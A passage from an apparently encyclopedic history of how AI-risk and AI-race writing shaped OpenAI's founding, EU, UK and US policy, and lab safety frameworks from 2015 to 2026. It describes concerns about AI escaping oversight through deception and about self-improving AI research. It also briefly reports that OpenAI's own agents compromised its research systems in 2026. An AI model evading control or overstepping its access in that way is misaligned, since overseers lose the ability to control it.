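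The emails that followed became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI in which the technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

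A month later Altman proposed to build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". In July he and Musk had dinner in Menlo Park with a group that included Sutskever, by then at Google, and Greg Brockman, formerly a senior engineer at the payments company Stripe. The guests discussed whether it was too late to start a laboratory that could compete. They announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges from donors including Thiel. Musk had insisted on the $1 billion figure because he thought Brockman's suggestion of $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

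These emails are good evidence because the founders wrote them while making the decision and did not expect the public to read them. They used the same arguments in private as Altman did in his essays, which counts against the view that talk of superintelligence was only marketing. But they were at least as worried about Google and hiring. On the day of the announcement, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to OpenAI's recruits, and proposed raising their pay. Tax filings show that OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. That February, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

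Another explanation, from Belsunces Gonçalves's *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), is that the habits of venture capital keep the promise of AGI alive. This fits DeepMind's early funding and the billions OpenAI raised later, but not OpenAI's first three years, when its donors could expect no return.

At the launch, Musk and Altman differed from Bostrom on openness, saying that the best protection against dangerous AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Bostrom told *Wired* in 2016 that if a button could do bad things to the world, "you don't want to give it to everyone". By then Sutskever privately agreed. In January 2016 OpenAI's founders had received a blog post in which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander warned that if AI improved very suddenly, publishing everything would help reckless people build it first. Sutskever answered that sharing everything was still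 the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", but that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

This is one of the clearest cases of a text about an intelligence explosion prompting a discussion of what a laboratory should do. OpenAI included the conclusion in its April 2018 charter, where it wrote that it expected to publish less as concerns about safety and security grew.

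By 2017 OpenAI's founders had calculated that they would need billions of dollars for computers, and had discussed turning OpenAI into a company. Musk wanted control of it. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and so did not want a structure in which Musk could become a dictator instead. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. He had given $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

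The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she dismissed his claims of breach of trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, and that his lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Because the case was dismissed on timing, the court never decided whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

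### Why people who feared superintelligence tried to build it

Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing an opponent, and the claim about OpenAI is hard to check, but his other claims are consistent with what is known about the 2010 summit. Yudkowsky did not take the tweet as a compliment, and has described the launch of OpenAI as a disaster for humanity's chances of survival.

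The founders saw no contradiction in what they were doing. They believed, as Vinge had, that competition made AI impossible to stop. They also believed that whoever built it first could have enormous power over what came next. In the 2018 charter they added that policy and safety advocacy alone could not influence the outcome, and that an organisation had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". Together, these beliefs implied that careful people should build the technology before careless ones did. Legg had made nearly the same argument to Yudkowsky in 2008.

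Critics argue that a company that joins the AI race because it thinks the race is inevitable makes it harder to stop and gives others the same reason to join. OpenAI's founders could answer that in 2015 a small non-profit had little effect on what Google was already spending. But later events favour the critics. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared an emergency and rushed to release a rival.

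The founders had seen the danger of a race to build AGI and tried to limit it in OpenAI's charter. They promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping it. They suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. But OpenAI would judge which projects qualified, and its founders had started it because they did not trust the laboratory then in the lead.

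## AI risk and AI race writing reaches governments, 2017–2024

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission for laws on robots. Its resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), begins with Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek. It also mentions the laws from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, under which a robot may not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself. Members of the Parliament wrote that these laws could apply only to the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. In SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), a legal commentator wondered whether the nineteenth century or the twenty-first had inspired the legislator.

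The old stories had little effect on the proposals, but newer writing about superintelligence may have had some. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg socialist in charge of the text, wrote in her draft *recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016) that AI could surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades" and threaten people's ability to ensure "the survival of the species". Bostrom had made a similar argument two years earlier, but Delvaux named no source, so the link is a guess. According to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, an official summary, members adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138. They reduced her warning to the possibility that AI could surpass people in the long term. They also rejected a robot tax to fund retraining for workers, as Insurance Journal (2017) reported, and dropped Delvaux's suggestion that governments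 seriously consider a general basic income.

The most controversial idea they kept was that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons". This was meant for cases where a robot keeps learning after its sale and injures someone in a way nobody could foresee, so a court may find no person at fault. The electronic person could owe the damages itself, and a fund could pay them.

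Critics thought the proposal would let manufacturers and owners escape responsibility. In April 2018, 162 experts told the Commission that it rested on a perception of robots "distorted by science fiction" (The Irish Times, *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*). Delvaux answered that the Parliament had only asked the Commission to study the question (Agence Europe, *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*). The Parliament dropped the idea in 2020, writing in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* that AI systems did not need legal personality because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

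The Commission took more interest in the ordinary parts of the resolution. In May 2017 it promised work on product liability, insurance for autonomous cars and research funding, as National Law Review reported. In 2022 it proposed a directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had harmed them, but it withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. American opposition may have influenced the decision, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), but the proposal's prospects had already looked poor. A revised Product Liability Directive covering software and AI did pass, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to Mondaq's *The great reversal in European AI governance*. Governments would have had to update product law for software even without speculative writing about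 AI.

### The pause letter and the AI Act

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and writing about the dangers of AI soon had a much larger audience. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also asked whether people should "develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Musk, who had paid for the institute's research grants in 2015, signed it. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, who signed on the first day, told Shani Murray that he doubted a worldwide pause was possible but thought the letter would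 raise awareness.

No laboratory paused, and no government required one to. But on 17 April, as Agence Europe reported, members of the European Parliament who were negotiating the EU's AI Act responded to the letter. Twelve of them wrote in the European Parliament's *A call to action on very powerful AI* (2023) that they disagreed with some of the letter's "more alarmist statements" but agreed that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They promised to add rules for foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many purposes, and asked the Commission's president and President Biden to convene a global summit. One of them, Dragoş Tudorache, called the pause proposal "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal", according to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation*.

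Lawmakers named the letter while they were writing the law, which is good evidence that it reached them but weaker evidence that it changed the law. The twelve members said that public access to powerful AI, and its rapid improvement over the previous year, had prompted them to reconsider their work. National governments had also agreed in December 2022 on a version of the Act that already included provisions on general-purpose AI, and they had drafted most of that version before ChatGPT came out.

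The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI by its uses, such as hiring or policing. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that scholars concerned with present harms, such as bias and surveillance, informed this approach. The final Act added a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's preamble lists problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" among these risks, along with models that copy themselves. Safety researchers had written about both for years, and neither had much to do with ChatGPT's effects on schools and offices.

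Some people who cited the pause letter soon wanted weaker rules. Cédric O (2023), a former French digital minister, began a May 2023 article with the letter and called for a common American and European framework. By autumn he was lobbying against strict rules for foundation models on behalf of Mistral, a French AI company he advised. The French, German and Italian governments also opposed binding rules. The systemic-risk category was part of the compromise, which placed the heaviest duties on only the largest models.

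### Sunak, Bletchley and the first safety institutes

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a small American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of people, including Hinton, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. That October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted their view in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the speech he also announced the world's first AI Safety Institute.

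Sunak said that people need not lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that because the biggest developers of the technology were giving the warning, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". The statement contained no argument or evidence about AI, and its influence came from who had signed it. Sunak thought it was too early to write laws for a technology that nobody fully understood, so he proposed studying and testing it.

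The statement came too late to start the British programme, because Sunak's government had already announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April. On 24 May, six days before the statement, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he invited them to a safety summit that Britain was already planning and persuaded them to let the taskforce test their models before release. O'Shaughnessy (2023) reported in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* that Sunak also spoke of the threat from "superintelligent" AI after a meeting with AI company heads. The executives could already reach him without an open letter, but the statement gave him a respectable sentence to quote in public.

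Another text probably had more influence on the taskforce's work. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, published a long article in the *Financial Times* urging governments to slow the race to "God-like AI". In June the government chose him to lead the taskforce. It had announced the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt safe AI, including its own national capabilities, but under Hogarth the team concentrated on testing other developers' models for dangerous abilities. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirms that the taskforce became the institute on 2 November, with Hogarth still as chair. Like Licklider at ARPA, he had described a problem in print and then received a public budget to work on it.

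The summit was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed there that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The companies promised governments early access to new models, though Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, found the promise short on detail. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* credits the summit with moving long-term risks to the front of the discussion.

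Many critics objected to the summit's focus on existential risk. Computer Weekly reported that a panel of experts at the Royal Society, speaking the day before Sunak's speech, complained that talk of existential risk was drawing attention away from harms already happening. Vice-president Kamala Harris made a similar point in London on the summit's first day. If a faulty algorithm takes away an old man's health insurance, she asked, is that not existential for him? She also announced an American safety institute. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government noted complaints about the summit's narrow guest list and "doom-laden focus", but gave Sunak credit for trying to lead. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* defends the summit as a very good idea, mainly because governments and companies needed to meet.

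### Biden's order and California's bill

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It required companies to tell the government about their largest models and share the results of safety tests. It also directed officials to watch for models that could help people make weapons or could escape "human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Biden's executive order on AI does not cite the pause letter or the extinction statement. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and that it had given him more to worry about. Biden saw it at Camp David, where Reagan had watched *WarGames* forty years before. But the film cannot have started the White House's work on AI. Reed said that Biden was already concerned,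 and the White House had negotiated voluntary safety commitments with AI companies within days of the film's release in July 2023.

California came closest to turning the writers' worries into law with Senate Bill 1047, which Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, test whether their models could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and be able to shut a model down. This link between writing and policy is the easiest in this history to trace, because the organisation that published the extinction statement helped to write the bill.

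California legislators passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that a model's size was a poor measure of its danger, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This challenged an approach that lawmakers and letter-writers had shared since 2023.

| Text | Models covered |
|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More powerful than GPT-4 |
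| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | More powerful overall than the current industry frontier |
| Biden's order, October 2023 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a cost above $100 million |

Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European threshold therefore covered GPT-4, while the American thresholds, like the letter's, exempted every model then on sale. The resemblance suggests that the drafters, like the letter-writers, believed danger grows with scale, but it does not show that they copied the letter. The companies also had an interest in such a threshold. O'Shaughnessy points out that the White House commitments mirrored lobbying by companies such as OpenAI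 and largely exempted products they were already selling.

### Fellows and think tanks

Besides the public letters and speeches, there was less visible work to bring these ideas to governments, and Open Philanthropy paid for much of it. The foundation spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and has long been concerned about catastrophic AI risk. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names three recipients of its money: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the RAND Corporation, and the Horizon fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Transformer, an AI policy publication, discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its main funder.

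People as well as money moved through this network. Jason Matheny researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, then founded CSET, worked in Biden's White House and became head of RAND. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting Biden's executive order on AI, particularly its reporting rules, after receiving more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The report is the best evidence that people who took writing about AI risk seriously shaped the order's text.

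Politico's earlier reporting on Horizon, that October, had led critics to object that Open Philanthropy, a billionaire's foundation, was paying the salaries of people who helped Congress write rules for an industry in which it had connections. Open Philanthropy had once given OpenAI $30 million and was close to Anthropic. The critics also feared that Horizon's fellows would steer Congress towards focusing on hypothetical disasters and adopting licensing schemes that favoured large companies.

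Horizon answered that it pursued no policy agenda and that the offices chose their own fellows. Its defenders could add that Congress had few technical staff, having closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and that outside bodies had paid for congressional science fellows since the 1970s. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were helping to pay for a different group of AI fellows. Congress had reason to want the help, but the conflict of interest remained. The critics established who was paying whom but did not identify any clause that a fellow had changed.

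### The race with China

The other line of writing started from fear of China. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer traces American talk of an AI race to that plan and shows how quickly companies began using it. Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that privacy rules on facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese competitors. DARPA's managers had used Japan's Fifth Generation computer project in much the same way.

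In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, urged the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and the government to tighten controls on chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. *Wired*, as cited by Transformer, attributes the key work to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, who had also served on the commission. The link between the commission's advice and the policy is therefore fairly well documented. It is less clear whether fear of superintelligence contributed, since the official reasons were China's weapons, military planning and surveillance of its own people.

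In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, joined the risk and race arguments together in "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay. Its main steps were:

1. The computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were worth about as much again. Together these made a tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. Such growth had taken models from the level of a preschool child to that of a clever high-school student between 2019 and 2023, so another jump of the same kind could produce AI able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027.
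2. A company could then run millions of artificial researchers and fit a decade of progress on algorithms into a year or less. Superintelligence would follow. This is Good's intelligence explosion, with dates.
3. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage.
4. China could catch up, because the American laboratories guarded their secrets badly and China could build power stations quickly.
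5. The United States should therefore secure its laboratories, build enormous computing clusters at home and keep a lead of a year or two, which would also leave time to make the technology safe. He expected the government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028, in something like the Manhattan Project.

The second step depends on artificial researchers multiplying faster than research gets harder, which Thorstad and others dispute. The fourth and fifth depend on China. Transformer argues that the Chinese government is not racing for AGI. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread existing AI through the economy and does not mention AGI, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme. This evidence weakens the claim that a race was already under way, but Aschenbrenner had predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the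 importance of AGI later. Several heads of Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI. A more troubling objection is that an American crash programme could itself persuade Beijing to start one. Aschenbrenner also had a stake in the argument, as he soon launched an investment fund, now worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests in energy, chips and data centres.

On 19 November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its first recommendation of the year, that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposal closely resembles the last step in the essay, which had been widely read in Washington, but the link is an inference from timing and wording. Altman had already proposed a Manhattan Project for AI to Musk in 2015 and used the comparison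 with officials in 2017. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the defence contractor Palantir, explained the proposal to reporters by citing China and the advantages that countries gain from adopting new technology first.

Aschenbrenner devoted long chapters to protecting the laboratories from spies and keeping superintelligence under control, and valued the lead over China partly because it would give more time for safety. The commission's specific proposals were long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and priority for their orders under defence procurement rules. If its members did take the idea of a race from the essay, they left out its reasons for caution.

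Opponents of regulation also appealed to the AI race. In 2024, a campaign site funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reports. Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing the bill, so it is unclear how much the argument influenced him.

### What ChatGPT explains

ChatGPT is the strongest rival explanation for nearly everything governments did about AI risk in 2023. Analysts estimated that it had 100 million users within two months, and ministers could try it themselves. In Britain, people who worried about superintelligence had reached Whitehall by September 2021, when the government said in its National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk of AGI with the wrong goals seriously. But the government gave the risk only a sentence and did not set up an institute. It committed the £100 million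 five months after ChatGPT's release.

The chatbot does not explain why officials chose to worry about extinction and loss of control. Its users were more obviously concerned with cheating, jobs, copyright and false information, and O'Shaughnessy argued in September 2023 that governments could have built their response around such problems. Chinese regulators also hurried to write rules for generative AI in 2023, but theirs dealt mostly with content, which had to reflect "core socialist values". They wrote different rules for much the same technology, which suggests that ideas already in circulation shaped the Western response. The comparison is imperfect, because censorship was an old priority in Beijing and some Chinese scientists had signed the extinction statement.

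The US restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot cannot have caused them. But its release changed what officials hoped the controls would achieve. Transformer reports that senior members of the administration then came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's phrase. In January 2025, Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's top officials had come back to the subject of China.

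## What AI laboratories do with writing about the future, 2024–2026

In 2024, while officials in Washington were starting to expect AGI soon, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published essays about the world it would create. Both run companies that spend billions of dollars a year and, like Licklider at ARPA, can act on their own writing without first persuading an official. This makes the influence of the essays hard to test, because an executive may write one to explain a decision the company has already made.

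### What the chief executives predict and ask for

Altman posted *The Intelligence Age* on his personal website on 23 September 2024. He wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", which would be between March 2030 and December 2032 if he meant two to three thousand. He mainly asked for abundant, cheap computing power, because he thought AI would otherwise become a scarce resource that mostly served the rich.

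Three weeks later came Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long and contains much more argument. Amodei imagined AI more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could exist as early as 2026. He rejected the idea that such a system would transform the world within days, because experiments take time, data run out and people have to agree to changes. His case for biology, the field he was most confident about, went as follows:

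1. About one major discovery a year, usually a general tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology.
2. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Amodei concluded that biology is short of talent more than anything else.
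3. Millions of AI scientists could therefore make such discoveries ten times as often, and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubted that they could fit a century into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

The second step relies on hindsight. CRISPR looks like an obvious opportunity now, but biologists in the 1980s knew of many other oddities in bacteria that led nowhere, and they needed experiments as well as talent to find out which ones mattered. If the third step is right, most cancers could disappear and people could live to about 150. Amodei also wanted democracies to form an "entente" that would get ahead in AI and deny their rivals advanced chips.

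In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". He expected AI to produce original insights in 2026 and robots to do useful physical work in 2027. The first forecast came true when AI systems proved several long-standing mathematical conjectures in 2026. Altman asked the industry to first work out how to make AI do what people want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and available to everyone.

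In January 2026, Amodei turned to the dangers of AI. *The Adolescence of Technology* asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing in a new country in about 2027. They might pursue goals of their own, help terrorists, help a dictator or a company seize power, put people out of work, or change society faster than it could adapt. Amodei expected AI to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He asked for laws that make AI companies disclose their safety tests, limits on chip sales to China, and progressive taxation. He did not ask anyone to stop developing AI, because he thought that slowing it substantially was "fundamentally untenable". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz liked much of the essay, but objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei dismissed people who were more worried than he was.

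### Essays as claims to authority

In February 2026 Barkett published a close comparison of the two essays from 2024. He found four features in both:

- The authors distance themselves from prophecy and then prophesy. Amodei complains of AI leaders who talk like prophets, then forecasts the end of most disease.
- They present AI as the next stage of history. Altman's sequence runs from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age, which hides the fact that particular investors and executives chose to build it.
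- They concede that there are risks, but the concession does not change the forecast.
- They make their companies seem indispensable without describing them as businesses. Neither essay discusses revenue, market share or investors.

Barkett argues that Altman and Amodei, rivals with such different styles, would not have written so similarly unless their position had pushed them to. But he compares them only with each other, and people outside AI companies have made the same claims. Vinge, who had no company to promote, argued in 1993 that nobody could prevent superhuman intelligence. Altman and Amodei may have inherited the idea that AI is inevitable from writers like him. The third point is also unfair to Amodei, who lists obstacles to explain why he expects biology to speed up tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

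By 2026 Amodei was making the fourth claim openly. He discussed Anthropic's policies throughout *The Adolescence of Technology* and said the company aimed to be an honest broker in politics. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* also noted this self-description.

### From intelligence explosion to threshold and target

Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines had been a subject for essays since 1965. From 2023 AI companies began to write it into their safety rules. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. Each company listed dangerous abilities and the safeguards it would need before a model acquired them. Later versions defined thresholds for AI that does AI research:

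| Company | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024, lower | AI could do all the work of a junior researcher who works remotely |
| Anthropic, 2024, upper | AI progress speeds up to about twice its average pace in 2018–2024 |
| OpenAI, 2025, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, 2025, "Critical" | AI research is fully automatic, for example improving models by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

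To explain its upper threshold, Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power behind the best models, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years of growth in one year would be 1,225-fold (35 × 35), which the company rounded to 1,000. OpenAI promised to halt development at "Critical" until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

In October 2025 OpenAI also made automated research a goal. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on a livestream with Altman that the company expected to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a much more capable AI researcher by March 2028. The Information called the idea a long-standing "holy grail" for such companies. According to a summary of *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), the goal now brings together OpenAI's work on reasoning,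 agents and how models work internally. Pachocki described "a whole research lab in a data center", which closely resembles Amodei's country of geniuses.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of creating an automated research intern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that the company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for each day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

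This resembles the promise-requirement cycle, in which a promise becomes a task with a deadline, but here OpenAI made the promise, set the test and judged the result. Its goal of building an automated researcher by March 2028 may also conflict with its safety commitments. Such a system could well meet OpenAI's own definition of "Critical", which would require the company to stop development unless the safeguards were ready.

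Anthropic has not set a similar date, but it has published more measurements. In a June 2026 report on AI that improves itself, it described a test of whether its model, Claude, could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The score may overstate Claude's ability, because people are more likely to have chosen badly at difficult points. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

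Even so, Anthropic did not think it had crossed its upper threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. This is compatible with the 26 per cent estimate. If Claude had done that share of the work instantly and people had done the rest at their usual speed, the research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. The real figure may be higher, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

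### The withdrawn promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead would help nobody. Anthropic also said its original plan had only partly worked. Other laboratories had adopted similar policies, as it had hoped, but governments had been slow to turn them into law. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports. Anthropic said it would still consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

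Amodei had given much the same reasons in his essay a month earlier. He argued that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would almost as quickly, and that if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian governments would carry on. He added in a footnote that Anthropic had often drawn lines that "turn out to be silly in retrospect". The essay closely matches the decision, but both probably came from the same discussions inside the company, so the essay is better evidence of Anthropic's reasons than of its own influence on the decision.

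Those reasons are strongest if rivals are close behind and would not slow down whatever Anthropic did. Rivals are close behind, but nobody knows whether they would slow down if Anthropic stopped, because no leading laboratory has stopped alone. Giving up the promise because competitors had not made it also raises a difficulty, since a promise to stop alone is only needed when competitors are not stopping.

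In its June report, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt advanced AI development, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. It wanted a pause that others could verify. The company therefore still supports a joint pause, though it no longer promises to pause alone.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement that Amodei signed, published another statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited the withdrawn promise. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, along with some people who want AI to develop faster. The Center had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.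 Its description of what Anthropic is doing is accurate. People still disagree about whether having a careful company near the front makes a joint pause more likely, because the company can influence governments and rivals, or less likely, because it makes the race faster.

### What followed from the essays

Anthropic and OpenAI made several of the decisions before their chief executives wrote the essays defending them. Both companies had safety policies before Dario Amodei wrote about a "country of geniuses" or Sam Altman about an "Intelligence Age". Anthropic published the latest version of Claude's "constitution", which describes the character and values it wants the model to have, before Amodei praised it in January 2026.

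The clearest exception is Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers, including automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. Anthropic released draft legislation on testing and a policy framework on lost jobs with the essay, and promised them "substantial financial backing", so the essay and the spending were parts of one campaign. But Amodei had previously asked only for disclosure, and he attributed his change of mind to Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose skill at finding security flaws had convinced him that the risks had arrived.

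Revenue explains much of the companies' spending on computers. OpenAI's sales rose from an annual rate of $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. Investors who saw those figures did not need essays about the future to persuade them. Amazon's chief executive has written nothing like *The Intelligence Age* and justifies its data centres mainly by demand for cloud computing, yet the company expected to invest about $200 billion in 2026.

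Expectations also matter because companies are building for customers they do not yet have. Amodei describes data-centre construction as a bet on future growth. Belsunces Gonçalves calls promises so distant that nobody can check them "deep hype", and argues that they sustain investment for longer than ordinary hype does. Altman's "few thousand days" comes close to this, but OpenAI's targets for 2026 and 2028 do not, because anyone can see whether the company claims to have met them and argue about the evidence.

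The older literature on the singularity explains the choice of research better than the size of the budget. Any software company would build a coding assistant, because customers pay for one. But a company would unite its work around building an automated researcher only if it also believed that AI that improves AI would matter more than any other product. A company interested only in sales would also have little reason to publish a threshold at which it would have to stop. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" includes the phrase "recursively self improving", which comes from the singularity literature.

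Amodei writes that he read Joy's article about grey goo when it came out and that it had "a profound impact on me". He rejects Joy's call for relinquishment, but he builds his discussion of terrorism on Joy's argument about small groups, and he fears that AI could give a disturbed loner the skills of a trained virologist. Since May 2025 Anthropic has run filters on its strongest models to block help with biological weapons, at close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of them. Joy clearly influenced Amodei, but the filters have another explanation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI, which introduced similar protections two months later, had test results suggesting that their models might soon be able to help novices with such weapons.

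When a laboratory did halt work, the cause was an accident. Gear Live (2026) reports that on 20 July 2026 OpenAI shut down a service it uses for training after its own AI agents compromised its research systems. After another incident, involving the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, it also paused some training of models due for release.

### Stories in the training data

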